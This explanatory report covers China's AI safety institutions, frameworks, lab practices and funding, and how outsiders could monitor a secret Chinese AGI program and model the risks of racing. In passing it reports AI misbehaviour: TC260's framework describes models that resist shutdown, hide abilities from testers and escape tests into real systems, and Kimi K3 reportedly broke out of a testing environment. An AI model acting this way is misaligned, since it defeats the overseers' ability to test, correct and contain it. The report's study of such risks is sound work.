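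| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory that mainly builds models | How to train and release its own models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank of the industry ministry | How to run its own safety tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of experts from other institutions | Nothing binding |
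| Concordia AI | Private research group in Beijing and Singapore | Its own research and advice |

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published in October 2026, calls TC260's working group on AI safety "arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China". The group's chairman, Zhou Bowen, therefore has perhaps the most say over China's safety standards, and he also runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds large models.

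CnAISDA has less authority than its name suggests. It appeared in February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) treated it as China's equivalent of other countries' safety institutes, which had formed a network without China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already found several government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work, including most of the institutions in CnAISDA.

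Unlike the British institute, which employs its own staff to test advanced models, CnAISDA has no staff or budget of its own, according to ChinaTalk. Its members keep their jobs at Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition that gives advice and represents China abroad. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, there are obstacles to turning such ambitions into influence.

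Some of its members have more influence as individuals. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and received a personal letter from Xi in 2024. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the government on AI governance, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. People like these may be able to warn senior leaders without going through a ministry, but the leaders would decide how to respond.

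Chinese AI safety researchers seem to have less influence through public argument than through helping to draft standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that many academic debates about AI governance have had limited influence on policy, while the CAC works through TC260, a standards committee.

### What the frameworks ask for

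Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, lists it among the main Chinese work on safety. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and sets two thresholds for each, a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks an unacceptable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line as usual while continuing to monitor it. If a model falls between the two lines, they should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend deployment, development or both.

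Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models against these thresholds in July 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models had crossed it for deception. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework is similar to those used by leading American companies, but it is voluntary, and developers can ignore the results.

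TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has more official backing. TC260 and the national computer emergency response team published version 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It is not binding either, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, though it may preview future standards and regulations. Version 2.0 grades a risk by how intelligent the AI system is, where people use it and how widely. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". An agent that drafts letters for one office would get a lower grade than the same agent running a regional power grid.

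TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that TC260 organized 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write it, and that they added an appendix on AI agents in which they ask for human approval of high-risk actions.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outrun human prediction and control. It describes models that resist being shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and into real computer systems to get a better score. Safety researchers in the West worry about the same behavior, so these ideas do reach the people who draft Chinese policy. But the framework also calls promoting innovation its first priority and counts foreign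 export controls among the safety risks. Its opening principles promise only to study common rules for catastrophic risks.

Binding rules for agents are beginning to follow. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehavior, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has proposed eight further standards, mostly to address everyday failures such as data leaks.

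In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments to manage risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and study the dangers of advanced AI. Zhipu had gone further at a summit in Seoul that May, when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

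Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has written of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him but objects that the Party's political goals constrain individual companies and scientists, whatever they agree to.

### What the laboratories do

Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk says Chinese developers do only what the law requires. If she is right, they do little about the worst dangers. Companies have no legal duty to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. ChinaTalk found in its report on the safety business that leading Chinese companies have scored poorly on benchmarks for such dangers, and that regulators have done little about it.

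Companies' disclosures mostly support Ottinger. Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in July 2025 and a D that December. Meta and xAI also got a D in December, and no company got better than a C plus. But the grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a company that tests its models privately gets little credit.

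Direct tests avoid this problem. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia tests foreign models too, so the trends are not specific to China.

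Chinese state bodies also test models. CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can now register for a new round. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

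After two weeks in China, Nathan Labenz set out to show that China takes AI safety more seriously than Americans think. He still concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones.

A few Chinese companies have begun to do more than they are required to. Zhipu says it has the technology company NetEase check its models for dangerous abilities before release, and it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Moonshot has restricted how Kimi can help with cyberattacks.

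In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and began looking for 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Shanghai newspaper that called the team the first such department at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed says the team will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models.

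That promise may be hard to keep. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then dissolved the team within a year. But ByteDance wasn't legally required to make its promise, so Ottinger's impression no longer fits every company, though it may still fit most of them.

### Who pays for safety research

ChinaTalk argues in its October article that Chinese safety research lacks money more than interest. Its writer, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but the country had only a handful of jobs for them apart from underfunded doctoral positions. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year, while independent work in China has "basically no money".

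One or two interested donors could change this, and China has 539 billionaires, according to Forbes. But the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the Party's leadership, and donors favor approved causes such as health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67 percent of the American total. One enthusiastic individual may be enough to support an unusual cause, but a company has to consider how its giving looks to officials.

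Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. A second 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police oversight. The researcher Shawn Shieh found that many Chinese nonprofits had received 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad. Within a few years of the law, they were getting about the same share from domestic sources.

Technical research is growing nonetheless. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Figures for two months are weak evidence of a trend, and the count doesn't measure whether companies use the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, and many of the other research groups are at universities.

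Some researchers work for companies that sell safety services. RealAI, for example, publishes papers on AI safety and offers research on loss of control and on how models work internally. But other companies buy its services mainly because they have to pass the CAC's review. According to ChinaTalk, demand for deeper testing could grow if the state made companies criminally liable for what their agents do.

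An AGI program could end the shortage quickly by giving safety researchers salaries and chips. But a researcher who objected to the program would then have almost nowhere else to work.

### What would mobilization change?

On the hopeful view, safety experts would gain the kind of authority that chief designers had in the missile program. Few officials could judge whether a model was deceiving its testers, so leaders would need specialists. Each large training run might need approval from scientists who now write voluntary frameworks.

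However, chief designers had to make a missile work, so an engineer who delayed a launch because of a faulty guidance system was helping the program reach its goal. A safety researcher may want to stop a model because it works too well, and leaders in a race would find that much harder to accept. The scientists with the best access are also likely to be building AI themselves. If Beijing asked Zhou Bowen to help run an AGI program, he would have to judge the safety of work he was responsible for.

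The opposite view is that mobilization would make safety researchers lose their independence, their foreign contacts and the right to publish. They still have useful contacts abroad. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside researchers from British and American institutions. ByteDance is hiring for its safety team in California as well as in Beijing and Shanghai, and says it will seek independent checks through academic partnerships. Researchers inside a secret program would probably have to give up most such work. They would learn later than others about new ways models deceive testers, and nobody outside the program could check their tests.

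The first weeks of COVID-19 support both views. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded and silenced Li Wenliang, a junior doctor who had warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a famous senior specialist whom Beijing had sent to investigate, said on state television that the disease was spreading between people. He helped to change policy, and the government sealed off Wuhan three days later. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer thinks a major AI incident could lead Beijing to respond as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what had happened.

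An AGI program would probably divide safety researchers in a similar way. A few senior scientists would have the attention of the country's leaders, and the rest would lose some of their freedom. But the senior scientists would rely on the other researchers for evidence, because the people who run the tests are usually the first to see something wrong. If those people are afraid to report problems, the senior scientists' access to the Politburo will be of little use.

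### How to tell which is happening

Three things would show safety researchers' influence better than committee seats or titles: whether a safety expert could stop a training run, whether that expert reported to someone outside the project, and what happened to people who objected.

The CAC's approval covers a model's release, not its training. The red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework would be a starting point for giving someone the power to stop training. A program would have to set them before the results came in, and name someone who could enforce them without the director's consent. American safety staff rarely have that much power. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough and executives decide, although a committee of the board can halt a release.

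ByteDance's new alignment team belongs to Seed, the unit that builds the company's models. This reporting line matters because it puts the researchers who study dangerous behavior inside the unit they may need to restrain. By August 2026 the company had reportedly also set up a department for AI data and safety that ranks alongside Seed, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes the department's work as mostly finding, making and cleaning data.

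Suppose, for illustration, that safety researchers' warnings have to go through three managers and each passes on 70 percent of those he hears. About a third would reach the top. A direct line to the head of the program would avoid this loss, but it would not help if the head had promised the Politburo a result by a certain date. The warnings would need to go to someone who was not responsible for meeting the deadline. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. According to The Standard, China has not proposed this and relies on duties placed on developers, standards and outside testing.

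Chinese AI researchers who dissent have little protection. Many Chinese laboratories have no policy to protect whistleblowers, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Researchers can still say a surprising amount. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek engineer who wrote in September that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", because other companies would go on without him. He cut short a remark about communism in case the censors blocked it. Calling for a slowdown would be riskier. When American AI leaders called for one that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

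American researchers are freer to object. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and his former colleague Jacob Coxon gave a similar warning after leaving, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A California law also protects employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks. But until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. A secret American program would restrict its safety staff further, because they could not discuss classified work in public.

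A good test of either country's program would be how it treated a researcher who had stopped a training run over a false alarm. If that person lost their job, colleagues would wait for stronger evidence before stopping another run, and with AGI that evidence might come too late.

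## What would outsiders still be able to see?

Other governments would probably notice a Chinese crash program for AGI, because it would need large data centers and many of the country's best researchers. They would find it much harder to tell how close the program was to success. American intelligence had the same difficulty with China's first atomic bomb.

### The estimate of August 1964

On 26 August 1964, seven weeks before China's first nuclear test, the US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*. New satellite photographs had convinced them that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. But they believed China did not yet have enough material for a bomb, so on balance they expected no test before the end of the year, though they did not rule one out.

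American analysts had expected China to use plutonium for its bomb, and they were watching a plant at Baotou that they took for a plutonium reactor. They knew about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou but underestimated its progress. By January it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb. The Americans discovered their mistake only after the test, when they found uranium-235 in the radioactive debris.

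The mistake did little harm, because Secretary of State Dean Rusk had other warnings and said publicly on 29 September that China might test a bomb soon. But the photographs had shown a tower in the desert, not how much uranium was leaving a building in Lanzhou. Similarly, analysts looking at a data center from above today can see the building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are doing.

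China also made itself harder to watch. In 1964 Mao began the Third Front, a campaign that spent more than a decade moving industry into the mountains of the interior, out of reach of American and later Soviet bombers. Planners scattered factories through valleys and put some in caves. In 1967 soldiers began hollowing out a mountain near Fuling, on the Yangtze, for a plutonium reactor. The government abandoned the unfinished project in 1984 and kept it secret until 2002.

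Hiding industry this way was expensive because the factories were far from their suppliers and often had poor roads. China could hide an AI program more cheaply, in an ordinary data center among hundreds of others.

### What outsiders learn now

Foreigners know a great deal about Chinese AI, mostly because Chinese companies tell them. A secret program would close each of these sources to a different degree:

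| Source | What outsiders learn now | What secrecy would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model's size, design, abilities and faults | Independent tests of the best models |
| Research papers | Training methods, amount of data, computing time | The basis for most estimates of training runs |
| Company accounts | Revenue and spending on research | Spending by any division that works for the state |
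| Conferences and visits | Who works on what, and what worries them | Informal corrections to the official account |

Outsiders can learn the most about what a model can do when its weights are open, because foreign testers can then run it without the developer's permission. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model broke out of its testing environment, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But even companies that release weights usually keep their training data and training code private, according to ChinaTalk.

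Outsiders can fill some of the gaps from papers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by that rule its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

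DeepSeek also reported that this took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At the chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is enough for 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The two figures agree if the chips achieved about 35 percent of their peak speed, a normal rate. Outsiders could therefore check one of DeepSeek's claims against another, but they would have to guess both figures if a laboratory published neither.

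Financial accounts are less detailed, but companies have legal reasons not to falsify them. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, have to tell investors what they earn and spend. If the state took over part of Zhipu, the part still listed would continue to publish accounts, and the sudden appearance of a large customer or an unexplained fall in spending on computing might be a clue.

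Visitors can learn things that written sources leave out. On a tour of Chinese laboratories, Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk learned that one Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build its own national AI. Conversations can also correct a misleading impression from the written rules. On paper, Chinese regulators do not test models for help with biological weapons before release. But Ottinger's colleague Irene Zhang thinks, from what she has heard, that the Cyberspace Administration is in close contact with the laboratories and probably has some idea of what their models can do.

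### The doors that are closing

Beijing restricted travel first among these sources. In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long treated nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies this way, but now officials were choosing people at private firms for their importance to the country, regardless of rank.

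The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September the authorities began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval for travel abroad too, even for short trips. A researcher whose family has to stay behind is less likely to remain abroad.

Rules that took effect on 15 September also let officials stop people from leaving China if they are suspected of breaking export or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security", according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). It is unclear whether an engineer could break those trade rules by describing an unpublished training method over dinner in Singapore, so many engineers would probably say nothing.

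The talks on curbing foreign access to models that became public in July covered both open and closed models, including some that companies had not yet released. The Straits Times also reported that officials had discussed treating any leak of private AI technology as a national security crime. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of control: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

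October's draft export rules are milder than the experts' top tier. The controls in the commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) exclude technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would receive "immediate approval upon filing", according to Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). Beijing had apparently not issued a final version of the rules by early December, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treats them as a proposal.

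Even so, the draft would give Beijing a new way to block the release of leading models, because companies would need a permit to publish the weights. An official who grants permits automatically this year could stop doing so next year. The draft also covers methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips and keeping them running when some fail, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These methods are among the things foreign analysts would most like to know about a large Chinese cluster.

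More models will come under the rules as they grow. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, and several companies whose next releases could cross it. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

The draft does not restrict apps and online services, so foreigners could still use such models through them, but they would learn less about the models than they can now. A developer can see who is testing an online model, block them, or change the model overnight, and outsiders cannot examine its weights.

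Some companies have moved in this direction before the rules are final. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, Ding and Anderson report, and Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models less capable of cyberattacks before release. That is good for safety, but it makes the models a poorer guide to what their developers can do. The estimates that put China seven or eight months behind the United States come from tests of released models. If companies now keep stronger versions for themselves, the true gap could be smaller than estimated.

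### What a satellite can measure

With less information from the companies, foreign governments would depend more on what they could measure from a distance. Satellites can find a large data center, and its cooling equipment and power lines show roughly how much electricity it can use. But according to ChinaTalk, nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's AI computing power, because outsiders do not know which chips are in the buildings or how heavily those chips are used.

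An invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose analysts correctly conclude that a site can draw 100 megawatts, and that each chip needs 2 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included. The site then has room for 50,000 chips. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier for a run the size of Grok 4's, each chip completes 2.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Three things are still unknown:

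| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Operations per chip in 100 days | 2.4 × 10^21 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
| Share of the time spent training one model | 30% | 90% |
| Size of the training run | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

The high figure is 18 times the low one, but a satellite photograph would look the same in either case. The low figure means the site has trained a model with about as much compute as China's largest known training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, while the high figure would put it close to the largest known run in the world.

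Analysts can narrow the range by estimating how many chips Huawei makes and how many foreign ones China has imported, which limits how many chips the country's data centers can hold in total. This method gives a better estimate of the national total than of a secret program's share. It also misses smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Electricity data have a similar weakness. A province's power statistics might reveal a huge new user, but they might not distinguish a data center from an aluminum smelter, which also runs day and night. They also could not show whether a laboratory had found a better way to train its models. Analysts who saw a modest data center and concluded that China was years behind could repeat the kind of mistake analysts made in 1964, when they watched the wrong plant.

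### Why people are hard to hide

Outsiders might learn more from watching people than from watching buildings, because China's best AI researchers form a small circle. If thirty of them stopped publishing and answering messages in the same spring, their former colleagues in California and London would notice.

Outsiders have inferred a secret program from a halt in publishing before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

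Mao's government managed to hide scientists. Wang Ganchang, one of China's leading physicists, worked on the bomb for 17 years under the name Wang Jing. But few foreigners could contact Chinese scientists then, and today's researchers have public papers, code and online profiles. The secret project to build an advanced lithography machine also gave its engineers false names, yet journalists described it in detail within a year of its first prototype.

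Larger programs are also harder to keep secret. If each of 500 staff independently had a 0.2 percent chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 percent. A leak would probably reveal that the program existed and who ran it. The program's technical progress might stay hidden much longer, because only a few people would understand the whole project and officials would watch them most closely.

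The state could avoid some of these problems by leaving the researchers in their current jobs. They would keep publishing minor papers under their own names while a sealed-off group in the same company did the secret work. Zhang thinks a model would be easy to hide "in plain sight" while so many Chinese companies are training and using AI.

### Does not knowing make a race more dangerous?

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of haste caused by an unseen rival. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, because German chemists had discovered fission in 1938. But the German army had decided by 1942 that a bomb was too distant to help win the war, and the German project stayed small. The Allies could not be sure of this until late 1944, more than two years later, when an American mission found the German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

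Knowing the truth earlier might have changed less than it seems. After the papers turned up, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost nobody else did. By then the project had money, factories and a second enemy in Japan. If an American AGI program began out of fear of a Chinese one, proof that the Chinese were far behind might likewise come too late to stop it.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In their model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

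The model depends on three quantities. A team's *capability* is how good it is at building AI. Its *safety level* is how much care it takes, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as would help. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winning team's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. *Enmity* is how much a team hates to lose. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if the other team wins safely, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

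For example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can let it win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or cut its own safety level to just under 0.4 and overtake, which is worth almost 0.4. It will overtake, so the leader can't be that careful and still win.

If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the other team gets 0.2 by letting the leader win. To overtake, that team would have to choose a value just below 0.2, which would be worth slightly less to it, so it stays behind. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

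In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, this leader could be completely safe, while with a lead of 0.05, the chance of disaster would be 90 percent. A close race is dangerous because the leader cuts corners when it knows the race is close.

Now suppose the teams know less. The model draws each capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum *m* equally likely. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of *m* divided by twice the enmity. If each knows only its own, it chooses that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity. Both results again have a maximum of 1. On average, the chance of disaster is then:

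| Maximum capability and enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 and 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own. But a real laboratory knows a good deal about its own abilities, so Chinese secrecy would only move the United States from the last column toward the middle one. That shift has no consistent effect on risk in the model. It makes no difference in the first row, lowers the risk in the second and raises it in the third.

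*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, finds that knowing a rival's capabilities does not always make a race more dangerous. The effect depends on how uncertain the race itself is. In the earlier model the higher score always wins, so a team that is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to overtake. But research also depends on luck, and if giving up safety only improves a team's odds, it may not be worth the danger.

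The effect of Chinese secrecy would therefore depend on the true gap between the two countries. If they were nearly level, it might be safer if neither knew. If China were far behind, as the figures for computing power suggest, secrecy would hide a fact that could let Washington slow down. In the same way, Germany's weakness could not reassure people who did not know about it.

Both models also leave out attacks on a rival's program and agreements between rivals. A government that cannot see a rival's program may bomb it by mistake or too early. It also cannot easily keep a promise to hold back if it has no way to check that the other side is doing the same. Secrecy increases these dangers, and they are a stronger reason to want some visibility than anything in the formulas for safety levels.

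### Ways to restore some sight

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September could help even if China revealed nothing about its program, provided that a warning quickly reached someone with the power to act. A warning that spent a day in the State Department would be worth much less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which proposes rules for an American state program, describes a system that the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. Within a year, that system cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

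Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a special office to follow rivals' progress and plan for a foreign AGI or a threat of attack. Such an office could at least keep a list of what it did not know. The 1964 estimate was careful about its conclusion but started from a wrong assumption about plutonium. An analyst assigned to argue that China was using uranium might have caught the mistake.

Inspections would reveal more but be harder to agree on, since Chinese experts fear spying. Inspectors could begin with less sensitive details, such as the number of chips in a building, the cables between them and the electricity they use. These would resolve much of the uncertainty in the satellite example without revealing the model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building some checks into the chips themselves. But neither country is likely to trust a device designed by the other, so the two would have to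 develop it together. Inspectors would also see only the sites that China declared.

Agreed signals would require the least from the two governments. In September 2024 China told the United States in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific, so nobody mistook the test for an attack. The two governments could give similar notice of very large training runs. They could start from the threshold in the draft Chinese export rules, which apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk notes that a 2023 American executive order and a California law use the same figure.

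No Chinese model was known to have reached that threshold by October 2026, so Beijing would give up little now by promising to announce the first one that does. The promise would be most useful if Beijing made it before either country had a secret program, while outsiders could still check announcements against published papers and weights. After that, false announcements would be much harder to detect.
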